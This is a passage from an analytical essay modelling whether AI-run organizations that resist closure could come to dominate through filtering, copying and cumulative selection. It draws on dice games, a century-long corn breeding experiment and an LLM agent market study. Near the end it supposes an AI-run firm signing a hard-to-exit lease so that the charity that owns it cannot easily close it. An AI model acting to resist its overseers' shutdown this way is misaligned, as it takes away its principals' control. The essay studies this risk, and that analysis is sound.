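Each year 20 percent of the 990 ordinary organizations fail. That is 198, the same number that founders add, so the total stays at 990. The self-perpetuating organizations gain two a year and at first lose only one every two years. Their losses grow with their number until there are 40 of them and two fail each year. They then make up 40 of 1,030 organizations, or 3.9 percent, and their share stays there.

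The general rule is that the number of organizations of a given kind settles at yearly foundings times average life. Hospital beds work the same way, since ten admissions a day and an average stay of three days will keep 30 beds full. Let E be total foundings per year, p the share of newcomers with the trait, and L1 and L0 the average lives with and without it. The two kinds then settle at pE × L1 and (1 − p)E × L0. E cancels out of the share:

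steady share = pL1 / (pL1 + (1 − p)L0)

The same result comes from following a single place in the industry that a new organization fills whenever the old one fails. Of 100 successive organizations in that place, one is self-perpetuating and lasts 20 years on average, while the other 99 last 5 years each, or 495 years in total. A self-perpetuating organization therefore holds the place for 20 of every 515 years, or 3.9 percent of the time.

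*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) studies a game in which a player rolls a ten-sided die, leaves it on the table for as many turns as the number showing, and then rolls again. The odds of rolling a high number never change, and the rolls average 5.5. But the number showing at a random moment averages 7, because high numbers stay on the table longer.

The steady odds are therefore the odds among newcomers multiplied by L1/L0. Living four times as long makes the odds four times as high, and they rise no further. In Case 1, the odds keep multiplying for as long as anything survives. Toman and Flegr (2017), in *Stability-based sorting*, make a similar point about snow. During a snowstorm, the less stable flakes keep disappearing from the snow cover but never run out, because the storm keeps bringing more in the same proportion.

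Self-perpetuating organizations become a majority under replenished filtering only if pL1 is greater than (1 − p)L0. These are the steady shares when ordinary organizations last 5 years on average:

| Share of newcomers with the trait | Average life 20 years | Average life 100 years | Average life 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 51.3% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 96.2% |
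| 30% | 63.2% | 89.6% | 97.7% |

So filtering alone can produce a majority of self-perpetuating organizations, even if most newcomers are ordinary and nobody copies the survivors. Suppose 30 percent of newcomers are self-perpetuating, the original hazards apply, and the population starts with the same mix, 300 self-perpetuating organizations and 700 ordinary ones. With 200 foundings a year, the number of ordinary organizations stays at 700, while the number of self-perpetuating ones climbs toward 1,200 and passes 700 after about 12 years.

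When average lives are long, the population takes a long time to reach the eventual shares in the table. If 1 percent of newcomers are of the long-lived kind and they last 500 years on average, their eventual share is just over half, but fifty years after starting with ten of them it is only 9.5 percent. Anyone who expects filtering alone to produce a majority within a few decades is therefore mostly predicting what kinds of organizations founders will set up.

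The same condition applies to Arbel and colleagues' claim that A-corps will be coherent "in equilibrium". If only one new A-corp in ten is coherent, the coherent ones must last more than nine times as long as the others to become the majority. That could easily happen if incoherent A-corps go bankrupt within six months, since the coherent ones would then need to last only four and a half years. If large reserves keep incoherent A-corps going for five years, the coherent ones would need to last more than 45 years.

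The ceiling rests partly on the assumption that every organization counts equally, which is open to question. Suppose instead that we measure shares by assets, that newcomers always start at the same size, and that every organization grows by 4 percent a year while it lasts. Growth then offsets part of each hazard, leaving effective hazards of 1 percent for self-perpetuating organizations and 16 percent for ordinary ones. The self-perpetuating organizations eventually hold about 14 percent of all assets, although they are still 3.9 percent of all organizations. If growth exceeds their 5 percent hazard, their total assets keep growing while those of the ordinary organizations level off, so there is no ceiling on their share.

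The other assumption is that p stays fixed. *From episodes to populations* (Adler, 2026) models simple units that combine at random into patterns, some of which last longer than others. In one illustration, AB lasts 10 generations and ABAB lasts 50. ABAB becomes common because it keeps forming and then lasts, although no ABAB copies another. This resembles Case 2, except that an ABAB forms when two ABs meet, which becomes more likely as ABs accumulate, so the mix of newcomers changes along with the population. Something similar could happen if founders assemble new organizations from services that surviving ones sell. If those services come with contracts that are hard to cancel, p could rise without anyone copying a whole organization, and the steady share would rise with it.

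### Organizations that never die

There is no ceiling in Case 2 if self-perpetuating organizations have a hazard of zero. Founders add two a year and none ever leave. Starting from none, their number after t years is pE × t, while the ordinary ones stay at (1 − p)E × L0. The two are equal when

t = ((1 − p)/p) × L0

which here is 99 × 5, or 495 years. After that the organizations that never die are the majority, and their share continues toward 100 percent.

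This is the exception behind Toman and Flegr's remark that "ultimately stable entities always prevail" in open systems over the long term. The remark holds only for things that never expire, and in this example, organizations of that kind take five centuries to outnumber ordinary ones. The time falls to 45 years if 10 percent of newcomers never expire. It falls to nine if ordinary organizations also last just one year on average, because fewer of them then exist at any moment.

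A limit on the size of the population also speeds up filtering. Suppose there is room for only 1,000 organizations, and founders fill each vacancy from the same mix, in which 1 percent never die. Each organization that never dies then takes up a place permanently. The ordinary share shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.002t), where 0.002 is p times the ordinary hazard, and falls to half after about 347 years instead of 495. Toman and Flegr likewise expect faster sorting in closed systems.

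A hazard of exactly zero is unlikely for anything that depends on electricity, hosting companies and courts. Over a few decades, though, organizations that never die and organizations that live very long would be about equally common. After fifty years there would be 100 organizations that never die, about 9 percent of the population, or about 95 if they lasted 500 years on average instead. The difference shows up much later, because the number of organizations with 500-year average lives levels off at 1,000. That is barely above the 990 ordinary organizations, so overtaking them takes about 2,300 years.

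### Case 3: newcomers copied from survivors

In Case 3 the population stays at 1,000, because a founder immediately replaces each failure with an exact copy of a random survivor. Let x be the share of self-perpetuating organizations. The population as a whole fails at a rate of 0.05x + 0.20(1 − x), and a fraction x of the replacements have the trait. Subtracting the trait's own losses, 0.05x, from its gains gives

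rate of change of x = x × [0.05x + 0.20(1 − x)] − 0.05x = 0.15x(1 − x)

This is the logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. Arthur uses it for a population of finches in which long-beaked birds are more likely to survive and reproduce. The share x rises slowly at first, by about 0.15 percentage points a year when it is 1 percent. Growth is fastest at 50 percent, at 3.75 points a year, and then slows again.

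Solving the equation gives odds of (10/990) × exp(0.15t), as in Case 1, because random copying adds to both kinds in proportion to their numbers, so only failures change their ratio. But the population now stays at 1,000. When the trait reaches half the population after 31 years, 500 organizations have it, compared with two in Case 1. After 61 years it reaches 99 percent.

| Years | Organizations left in Case 1 | Share with the trait, Cases 1 and 3 | Share with the trait, Case 2 |
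|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 140 | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 22 | 16.9% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 4.7 | 47.6% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 1.7 | 80.3% | 3.5% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 98.8% | 3.7% |

The difference between Cases 2 and 3 is clearest in the life expectancy of newcomers. Frozen Evolution's *In the course of evolution, complex structures emerge*, part of an online biology textbook, explains that the life expectancy of new individuals rises under selection but stays the same under sorting. In Case 2 it is 5.15 years on average, however long the process runs. In Case 3 it starts at 5.15 years, reaches 12.5 when half the population has the trait, and approaches 20. It can't exceed 20 because exact copying produces nothing that lasts longer than the original ten. In a series of simulations of organizations, Knudsen (2019), *The role of selection processes in organizational evolution*, also found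 that the distinction between subset and successor selection had important consequences for productivity and fitness.

Real founders would presumably do some of each. Suppose some newcomers copy a random survivor, the rest follow the 1 percent entry mix, and the population stays at 1,000. If a tenth of newcomers copy, the steady share of self-perpetuating organizations is 5.6 percent, not much above Case 2. If a quarter copy, it is 19 percent, and if half copy, it is 68 percent. The share starts to climb steeply at about a quarter because self-perpetuating organizations then begin to replace themselves through copying. While these organizations are rare, founders set up about one newcomer a year for every five existing organizations. A self-perpetuating organization lasts 20 years on average, so it would leave four copies if every newcomer copied a survivor, and one if a quarter did.

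B can therefore come true without universal inheritance, although this calculation assumes that founders choose at random which organizations to copy. If founders prefer to copy ordinary organizations, the self-perpetuating ones break even when each is copied a quarter as often per year as each ordinary one, because they live four times as long. Below that rate, the trait declines even though it still helps organizations survive. Toman and Flegr observe that among things that copy themselves, those that put little into their own upkeep and a lot into reproduction may easily prevail.

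### How good the best survivor can be

The calculation so far assumes that an organization either has the trait or lacks it. Resistance to closure could also vary by degree, measured for example by how many months a determined owner would need to shut an organization down. Filtering can raise the average resistance among the survivors, but no survivor can be more resistant than the most resistant organization that entered.

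Arthur and Nicholson show this with another dice game. Each of a large number of ten-sided dice is rolled once and stays in play for the number of turns it shows. The ones leave first, then the twos, and so on. For dice with M faces, the average of those still in play at turn t is (M + t)/2, so here it starts at 5.5 and rises by half a point a turn until only tens are left. It can't rise further because no die can show an eleven. Arthur and Nicholson call the rise a "sampling artefact".

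Unlike a die roll, the normal distribution (the bell curve), which many measurements roughly follow, has no maximum, so the limit depends on how many organizations enter. The best of N random draws should lie near the level that only one draw in N would exceed. For 1,000 draws, that level is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best is slightly higher, about 3.2, because the best draw sometimes lands far beyond it. For a million draws, the expected best is about 4.9.

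If resistance to closure averages 12 months with a standard deviation of 3 months, the best of 1,000 organizations should resist closure for about 22 months and the best of a million for about 27. A thousand times as many attempts adds only five months. The limit depends on how many organizations have ever entered, not how many exist at one time, so replenished filtering does raise it gradually. But at 200 foundings a year, reaching a million entrants would take 5,000 years.

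Better designs raise the limit much faster than more foundings do. If founders learn to build organizations that are one standard deviation more resistant on average, the expected best of 1,000 rises from 3.2 to 4.2 standard deviations above the original average. Getting the same improvement without better designs would take about fifty times as many foundings.

The figures of 3.2 and 4.9 hold only for the normal distribution. Cash reserves, for example, might be much more unequal. If each doubling of reserves makes organizations with at least that much four times as rare, the richest of a million entrants will typically have about 32 times as much as the richest of a thousand. Filtering still can't go beyond the best entrant, but the best entrant may then be far above the average.

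In practice, the survivors usually fall short of the limit. The best entrant may fail early through bad luck, and entrants that are nearly as good have almost the same risk of failure, so filtering takes a long time to separate them from the best.

Exact copying doesn't raise the limit either, because it only makes more copies of the best entrant. Cumulative selection can raise it, which matters most for complex traits. Something like this happens in another of Arthur and Nicholson's games, where the die starts with one face and gains another each time it lands on its highest number. The average then has no upper limit, but it grows slowly and is only about 12 after a thousand turns.

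## Checking whether selection can accumulate

Exact copying can fill an industry with copies of the most durable organization that ever entered it, but it can't produce a more durable one. Founders have to copy with changes to do that, so that new variants start from designs that have already lasted.

Spreading a design also makes it easier to improve. In *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, Charlat, Ariew and colleagues (2021) compare replacement with and without copying, a contrast similar to the one between Cases 2 and 3. They conclude that copying makes cumulative change much more likely because the next improvement can build on a type that is already very common.

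Suppose that in Case 3, one copy in 1,000 of a self-perpetuating organization happens to gain an extra protection. At the start, when ten of the 1,000 organizations are self-perpetuating, founders make about two copies of them a year, so the extra protection should take about 500 years to appear. Once all 1,000 are self-perpetuating, founders make 50 copies a year, and the wait is about 20 years. Under replenished filtering, nobody copies the survivors, so their success doesn't make the extra protection appear any sooner.

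### The lottery model

Arthur quantifies the difference with a guessing game based on examples from Neander and the biologist Richard Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and opens on Hamlet's phrase "methinks it is like a weasel", written without spaces. Someone who spins every wheel once a second should expect to take about 10^25 years to open it. If they instead leave each wheel alone once it shows the right letter, they should expect to finish in about ten minutes, even if they have to get the letters right one at a time from left to right.

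In general, suppose the phrase has L letters from an alphabet of b letters, and N people search independently. If they start afresh every time, the average number of trials each of them needs is

random search = b^L / N

For one person who keeps the right letters, let p be the chance that a given wrong letter comes right in one trial. If the letters have to come right in a fixed order, the average is

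ordered search = L/p − (L − 1)

This is close to L/p when p is small, and the correction allows for lucky trials that put several letters right at once. If the letters can come right in any order, all the wrong ones have a chance in every trial, and the search is faster still:

unordered search ≈ (ln L + 0.577) / p

The number of trials a random search needs grows exponentially with the phrase length L, so adding searchers makes little difference. A billion trials are enough to find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion people making a billion trials each can find one of only about 12. Arthur uses the same reasoning against the idea that, with about a trillion stars in the galaxy, a self-regulating planet could arise by luck.

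An organization that needs ten arrangements to withstand closure, with a one in ten chance of getting each one right, is like a ten-letter phrase in a ten-letter alphabet. These are the average numbers of foundings needed to get every arrangement right, if the cumulative searches redraw each wrong arrangement every time:

| Arrangements needed | Random search | Cumulative search, fixed order | Cumulative search, any order |
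|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 46 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 91 | 29 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 181 | 36 |

At 200 foundings a year, ten billion random foundings would take 50 million years. A single line of copies would need 91 versions on average, or 29 if the order didn't matter. Arthur's count leaves out the time a better version takes to spread. In standard genetic models, the time a beneficial change takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population's size. A large population therefore takes longer to adopt improvements, though it tends to find them sooner.

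The cumulative figures also assume that every right arrangement helps as soon as it is in place. Arthur illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if any string of letters is allowed along the way, but if every step has to be a real word, the player needs a route such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL, and some pairs of words may have no route. Similarly, every version of an organization has to stay in business. A second hosting company may be worthless until the organization has enough cash to pay it, so the arrangements have to be found in a certain order. If none of the ten arrangements helps until all ten are present, partial progress doesn't improve survival and the search is random again.

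How complex a trait is depends on where the search starts. Arthur calls an adaptation complex if a random search would take unreasonably long to find it, so a phrase is no longer complex once only one letter is wrong. Suppose a vendor sells founders a starter package that already has eight of the ten arrangements right. One founding in 100 would then get the other two right by chance, and filtering could select those organizations without any inheritance from survivors. A regulator who wants to know whether a defense needs cumulative selection should therefore look at what founders can buy ready-made.

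### Conditions and the error threshold

Arthur turns the model into three conditions for cumulative selection. They apply to any entity with features that can change:

- The features vary randomly over time.
- Different states of the entity last for different lengths of time.
- The rate of variation stays below an error threshold, above which gains disappear before anything can build on them.

The list doesn't require reproduction, so it also covers a single organization that keeps changing itself. For a population, exact copying fails the first condition and replenished filtering fails the third. If new organizations inherit their traits but those traits don't affect survival or copying, changes may accumulate, but selection doesn't direct them.

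Arthur calls these conditions sufficient as well as necessary, because the lottery model meets them and its gains accumulate. But the model also builds in a route to the target, since every correct letter counts as progress. A population of organizations could meet all three conditions and still get stuck at four arrangements because the fifth gives no advantage without the sixth. Meeting the conditions makes accumulation possible, but anyone predicting a particular ten-part defense also has to show that the steps toward it improve survival.

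To calculate the error threshold, suppose that copying sometimes disturbs a part that was already right. Let ν be the chance that a new version redraws such a part, and μ the chance that it redraws a wrong one. If the parts can come right in any order, the threshold is

ν = μ / ((b − 1)(L − 1))

Suppose a defense has ten arrangements, each redraw has a one in ten chance of being right, and every wrong arrangement is redrawn in each new version. The threshold for redrawing right arrangements is then 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. At that rate, each arrangement is right 90 percent of the time in the long run, and all ten are right together in about 35 percent of versions. If new versions redraw right arrangements 10 percent of the time, all ten are right together in only about one version in 600. A defense with twenty arrangements has a lower threshold, about 0.6 percent, because there are more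 arrangements to lose.

If the parts have to come right in a fixed order, Arthur's threshold is much looser, about 10 percent in the ten-part example. But at that rate, a finished set would lose nearly one part with each copy, so staying below the threshold is probably not enough to build the full set.

The player can also see which letters are right, under the rules of the game, and leave those alone. Founders usually don't know which arrangements would defeat an attempt at closure, and their copying errors affect right and wrong ones alike. The right arrangements can outlast the wrong ones only if organizations with more of the right ones survive longer or attract more imitators. Arthur suggests treating ν as the rate of loss after selection has removed some of the damaged copies.

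Some parts of an organization can be copied more faithfully than others. A new AI-run firm can start with a perfect copy of another firm's prompts and software, but it has to open its own bank account and sign its own hosting contracts. If several of the ten arrangements have to be set up anew in this way, the firm may copy its files perfectly and still lose too much of the whole defense.

### How fast an inherited advantage fades

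Some traits vary by degree, such as how many months an organization can resist closure. For these, let r be the fraction of a parent's advantage over the original average that its offspring keep. After g generations, r^g of the advantage is left. After four generations, that is about 6 percent if r = 0.5, 66 percent if r = 0.9, and 96 percent if r = 0.99. Yudkowsky's argument against the evolution of companies relies largely on this kind of fading.

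Repeated selection can replace what fades, but only up to a point. Suppose that in every generation founders copy organizations that beat the current average by a fixed amount, s. The next generation's average lead over the original population is then r times the sum of the old lead and s. The lead stops growing when each generation loses as much as it gains, which happens at

largest average lead = s × r / (1 − r)

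In the earlier example, organizations resisted closure for 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months. Suppose founders always copy organizations that resist for 3 months longer than the current average. At r = 0.5, the average can never rise more than 3 months above where it started. At r = 0.9 the limit is 27 months, and at r = 0.99 it is 297 months, or almost 25 years. The best of 1,000 random entrants was already about 10 months above the average, so at r = 0.5 the average never reaches the level of the best random entrant. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 24 months to the limit, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 270. We can therefore infer little about accumulation from a claim that AI-run firms copy each other more faithfully than human firms do, unless it includes an estimate of r.

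### A century of selection in corn

A breeding experiment at the University of Illinois shows how far selection can go when gains carry over from one generation to the next. It began in 1896 with 163 ears of one variety of corn. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reports that their oil content ranged from 3.84 to 6.02 percent and averaged 4.70. Each year the breeders analyzed a few rows of kernels from each ear and planted the remaining kernels from the oiliest ears in a separate plot. In other plots they grew strains selected for low oil, high protein or low protein.

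After ten generations, the high-oil strain averaged 7.37 percent oil, so an ordinary ear was oilier than the best ear in the founding crop. *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition* (Winter, 1929) reports that the average reached 9.86 percent in 1924. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports trials in which it was 22.4 percent by the hundredth generation.

Selecting among the original ears could not have come close to this result. Dudley gives the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains after 61 generations as 34 times the "phenotypic standard error" of the original population. If that term means the standard deviation among ears, the standard deviation was about 0.41 percentage points. On a normal distribution, the best of a million original ears would then have had about 6.7 percent oil. The average ear of the hundredth generation would have been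 about 43 standard deviations above the founding average.

Winter traced the pedigrees through the seed-bearing parents and found that after 28 years every ear in the high-oil strain descended from a single founding ear, which had 5.65 percent oil, less than the founding maximum of 6.02. Filtering would have favored the oiliest founder, but under cumulative selection it also matters how good a founder's descendants can become. The strain also got genes from other plants, though, through their pollen.

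Inheritance in the experiment was far from perfect as measured by realized heritability, a common measure of how much of the selected parents' advantage over their own generation shows up in their offspring. Dudley puts it at 0.50 for the high-oil strain in the first nine generations and at 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Yet the strain's average oil content rose by 0.16 percentage points a generation late in the experiment, compared with 0.22 at the start. Low heritability only slows accumulation because it reduces how much of each new advantage gets through, whereas r measures how much of the whole accumulated lead remains, so accumulation stops if r is low. The late gains were nearly as large as the early ones even though the strain's lead was many times larger by then, so there is little sign that the strain was losing a fixed share of its lead each generation.

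Geneticists disagree about where the continuing variation came from. Dudley favors the explanation that many genes had oil-raising versions that were present but rare in the founding variety, and estimates 69 such factors, with the favorable versions at an average frequency of about 0.2. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports a later analysis that found at least 50 stretches of DNA affecting oil, none of which explained more than 2 percent of the difference between the strains. At Dudley's figures, drawing one copy of each factor at random would produce all 69 favorable versions about once in 10^48 attempts, and since each plant has two copies, a plant with only favorable versions would be rarer still. Nearly all the favorable versions could therefore have been present in 1896 without any plant having close to the full combination.

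New mutations may also have contributed. Dudley reports the geneticist Bruce Walsh's argument that they are necessary to explain the results. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes selection for flowering time in highly inbred corn, which had little variation to begin with, and concludes that a steady supply of mutations probably helped keep the response going. Another possibility is that a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present. Selection would then keep creating useful variation, because genes that made no difference in the original plants would start to matter in the selected ones. Some crosses between the strains fit this explanation, since their offspring had less oil than the average of the two parents.

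The explanation based on rare genes implies that organizations can produce something new by recombining existing parts. A founder might take a charter from one firm, a funding plan from a second and a hosting setup from a third, roughly as pollination combined genes from different corn plants.

Accumulation also has limits. The low-oil strain stopped changing after about 76 generations. Most of the oil in a kernel is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. In the ear with the least oil, 0.69 percent, Winter found that four-fifths of the kernels had no germ. An organization could reach a similar limit if its protections became too expensive for it to remain profitable.

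The experiment is also much closer to domestication, as Boudry and Friederich describe it, than to an open market. The breeders measured the trait they wanted every year, kept roughly one ear in five and continued for more than a century. They did not design the high-oil plant, so the result shows that selection can build an elaborate combination that nobody planned, but not that a market would select for one trait so consistently. Selecting for one trait also affected others. Smith found that selection for high protein lowered the yield, even though the breeders took seed only from the most productive rows for much of the first decade.

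### Language-model agents in a simulated market

Populations of AI agents can go through many rounds of copying much faster than corn. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which agents repeatedly decided how much to give one another. The better-performing half survived each of ten generations, and new agents devised their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not rule out that each model's strategies would have shifted in the same direction whichever agents survived.

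Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a condition without selection to deal with this problem. Each run had 20 agents, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. There were three conditions, with ten runs of each:

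- In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and the length of its answer cost nothing.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models produce.
- In the neutral condition there was no money, and the experimenters removed two random agents each round.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". In the neutral condition, they picked from the whole population instead. The rewriting instructions did not mention accuracy or cost. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and did not know the payment rules, so they could not plan for the market they were in.

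The payment rules were severe. An agent in the accuracy market had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to avoid losing money, and it would go bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. An agent in the token market had to use fewer than 100 tokens per answer, about a third of the initial average, to make a profit.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lines left, out of 20 |
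|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

The changes in both markets were statistically significant, but the rise from 38 to 67 percent in the neutral condition was not. Its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real change) was 0.039 before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making 12 tests and 0.117 afterward. Still, ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewriting itself may have favored longer, more careful prompts, a bias that would belong to the transmission term in the Price equation.

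Selection still made a difference, since final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower in the token market. The 29-point rise in the neutral condition doesn't measure how much of the accuracy market's 57-point rise was caused by rewriting, because the neutral condition involved more than twice as many rewrites, giving any bias more chances to act.

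Pilgrim and colleagues are most struck by the collapse of accuracy in the token market, which neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Agents that wrote more tended to be right more often, with a correlation of 0.82, so selection for short answers also produced wrong ones. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator". They write that the outcome resembles the selfish behavior Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. They conclude that controlling agents through incentives may risk changing behavior that the incentives don't cover. They also say the result bears on whether aligning individual models is enough to control systems in use. They present the experiment as a minimal demonstration with one model and one kind of task, and do not claim that it shows how real markets will behave.

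It is a good demonstration that selection and inheritance can change a population of AI agents without any planning. It is much weaker evidence of accumulation, especially in the accuracy market. That market replaced 0.74 agents a round for 25 rounds, or about 18 or 19 in total, which is roughly one turnover of a population of 20. A typical agent at the end was probably only one or two rewrites away from a founder, which leaves little room for improvements to build on one another. The token market had about two and a half turnovers. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder, so inheritance clearly shaped the result, but a founder's line can take over without getting much better.

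The experiment also had no condition in which unrelated newcomers replaced the failures, which would have isolated the effect of filtering. A rough calculation suggests that filtering could have raised accuracy a lot in the accuracy market. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 37 percent of the first prompts always gave the right answer and the rest never did. Each agent with a bad prompt would go bankrupt on its third answer. If a fresh rewrite of the original prompt replaced it, with the same 37 percent chance of being good, about 98 percent of the agents would be accurate by round 25, even though no newcomer had inherited anything from a survivor. Real prompts were surely less clear-cut, so filtering would have raised accuracy less, but a rise to 94 percent does not by itself require inheritance.

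Running that missing condition would show how much copying the survivors added. To test for accumulation, the experimenters could check whether descendants went beyond the founding range, as in the corn experiment. Each run of the accuracy market used about 39 prompts in all, and each run of the token market about 69, so the fair comparison is with the best of 39 or 69 independent rewrites of the original prompt. Testing every prompt on many new problems would keep a lucky one from looking good. Accuracy on these problems is a poor trait for this test because no descendant can beat a founder that is always right. Harder problems and several hundred rounds would make it possible for later prompts to do better than any independent rewrite.

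## Allowing for organizations that redesign themselves

Each agent in Pilgrim and colleagues' market kept the same instructions for as long as it lasted, so the population could change only when one agent replaced another. The agents in an AI-run firm, by contrast, can rewrite their own instructions, switch suppliers or reorganize the work, then keep the changes that turn out well and undo the rest. A firm that does this every week for ten years could end up very different from the one its founder set up. Neither filtering nor reproduction describes this process, because it can happen even if no other firm fails and nobody copies anything.

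### Pando

Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection don't mention offspring, and one of his examples is a single organism, a grove of quaking aspen called Pando that covers about 40 hectares. All its stems grow from one root system, which sends up new stems as old ones die. Stems in good soil, away from grazing animals, tend to outlast stems in poor spots. New stems come up within 30 to 40 meters of an existing one, so patches that keep their stems also get more of the new ones. Arthur argues that this process can explain the grove's shape and density.

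The short distance between old and new stems plays the same role as inheritance in a population. If new stems could appear anywhere, those in good soil would still last longer, but their replacements might come up hundreds of meters away, so the good patches would not keep getting denser. Arthur calls this kind of continuity "memory", a term he credits to the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau among others. An AI-run firm's memory could be the saved file of instructions that each revision starts from. If its agents wrote new instructions from scratch every week, the firm would change constantly without building on earlier revisions.

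Philosophers of biology had already been loosening the link between selection and reproduction. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, drew on clonal plants, colonial organisms and ecosystems to argue that the persistence of lineages can serve as a measure of fitness. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, built simple computer models in which natural selection occurs among things that neither reproduce nor inherit. When mutation kept supplying new variation in these models, reproduction and heredity evolved as adaptations. A population that starts with filtering alone may therefore evolve reproduction and heredity later. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, reviewed several of these attempts and proposed a revised version of Lewontin's conditions. Most of this work still assumes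 a population. Arthur drops that requirement too, so his account can cover a single firm.

Arthur himself raises the worry that almost anything that changes would then count as selection. Earlier critics had said that selection for persistence could explain nothing interesting, but he thinks the more natural complaint is that it covers too many processes. He answers that some kinds of change still fall outside it. Learning French is one, since nobody does it by "speaking random gibberish to French people" until someone replies. He is also happy for biologists to reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce.

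This answer is limited because Arthur also counts the training of neural networks as cumulative selection. Each training step adjusts the network in a direction that should reduce its errors on a random sample of data, so the changes are far from guesses. If that qualifies, it is hard to see why a firm whose agents try out sensible improvements would not, or where sensible improvement turns into something more like learning French. One lasting organization can accumulate changes whether or not the process is called cumulative selection.

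A more practical difference is that Pando can lose a stem and carry on, whereas a bad enough change can destroy a firm. Arthur notes that his conditions assume the entity does not go extinct. If each revision has a 1 percent chance of ruining the firm, its chance of surviving 100 revisions is 37 percent. A firm can build on its changes for long only if most of its mistakes are small enough to reverse.

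### Search and inertia

Scholars of organizations have long disagreed about how much firms change. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. Hodgson's *Understanding Organizational Evolution* describes a routine as a team's capability to carry out a sequence of actions, such as handling a refund. Firms look for better routines, which organisms do not do with their genes. They mostly use local search, trying alternatives close to what they already do. A firm that makes only small changes usually performs about as well after each one as before it.

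Hannan and Freeman, the organizational ecologists, were more pessimistic. In their theory of structural inertia, the core parts of an organization, such as its structure and control systems, depend heavily on one another. A small change in one can force changes in many others and disable routines that used to work. Deep change is therefore dangerous even when the new arrangement would be better, so they expected industries to change mainly through the entry and exit of organizations.

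The evidence on how redesign affects organizations is mixed. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, cite a study of American carmakers in which new structures and unfamiliar routines raised the risk of failure, while changes that built on existing routines did not. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, which introduces a journal's special issue, describes research by Pontikes and Barnett on organizations that moved quickly into newly promising areas of knowledge. These organizations gained less in the market from the move because they had no history of commitment to those areas. Hodgson considers the relative importance of failure and adaptation largely an empirical question, and points out that Darwin's theory had room for both.

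In an AI-run firm, inertia would probably be uneven. Its agents could rewrite their instructions in a minute, but changing the firm's ownership or getting out of a ten-year contract might take as long as it does in any other firm.

Filtering also has less effect the faster firms change, because a trait must last long enough to affect which firms fail. Yet existing firms can gain new traits only by changing. Suppose self-perpetuating organizations have the earlier hazard of 0.05 a year and ordinary ones 0.20, no newcomers enter, and organizations switch at random between the two kinds. If they never switched, nearly all the survivors would eventually be self-perpetuating. If each switches once every 20 years on average, the self-perpetuating share settles at 77 percent. If each switches every two years on average, it settles at 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent that random switching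 alone would produce.

Real firms don't switch at random. When they change quickly, their own changes mostly determine how the population develops, so it is important to know why a firm keeps one change and drops another.

### What decides which changes stay

According to the theory associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Hodgson points out that these include injuries and the effects of ageing, so the theory also needs selection to explain why the harmful ones don't build up. A firm that revises itself has the same problem, because it collects outdated instructions and bad contracts along with its improvements.

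Suppose a charity sets up an AI-run firm to drive patients to hospital appointments, and plans to close it once the hospital runs its own service. The firm's agents come up with three changes:

- A spare van on call would get more patients to the hospital on time, but it would cost $2,000 a month.
- A fee for late cancellations would bring in $3,000 a month, but some patients would stop booking.
- A ten-year lease on a depot would cost $1,000 a month more than the present short-term rental and would carry a heavy penalty for leaving early. It would do nothing for patients.

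A firm that judges the ideas by the charity's goal gets the van and rejects the other two, while one that judges them by monthly profit introduces only the fee. After a few years of similar decisions, the first firm provides a better service and the second makes more money, although both started with the same agents and ideas.

Now suppose nobody compares the changes with anything. The agents adopt all three and keep each one until something forces them to drop it. They drop the van in the first month that money is short, and the fee when the hospital complains. They keep the lease because leaving would cost too much. If this continues, the firm will accumulate arrangements that are hard to end, much as Pando's stems are densest where stems last.

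An agent could also aim at survival directly and sign the lease because the penalty would discourage the charity from closing the firm. Unlike the unmanaged case, this involves a designer with a goal, which can look for protections that would never have turned up by accident.

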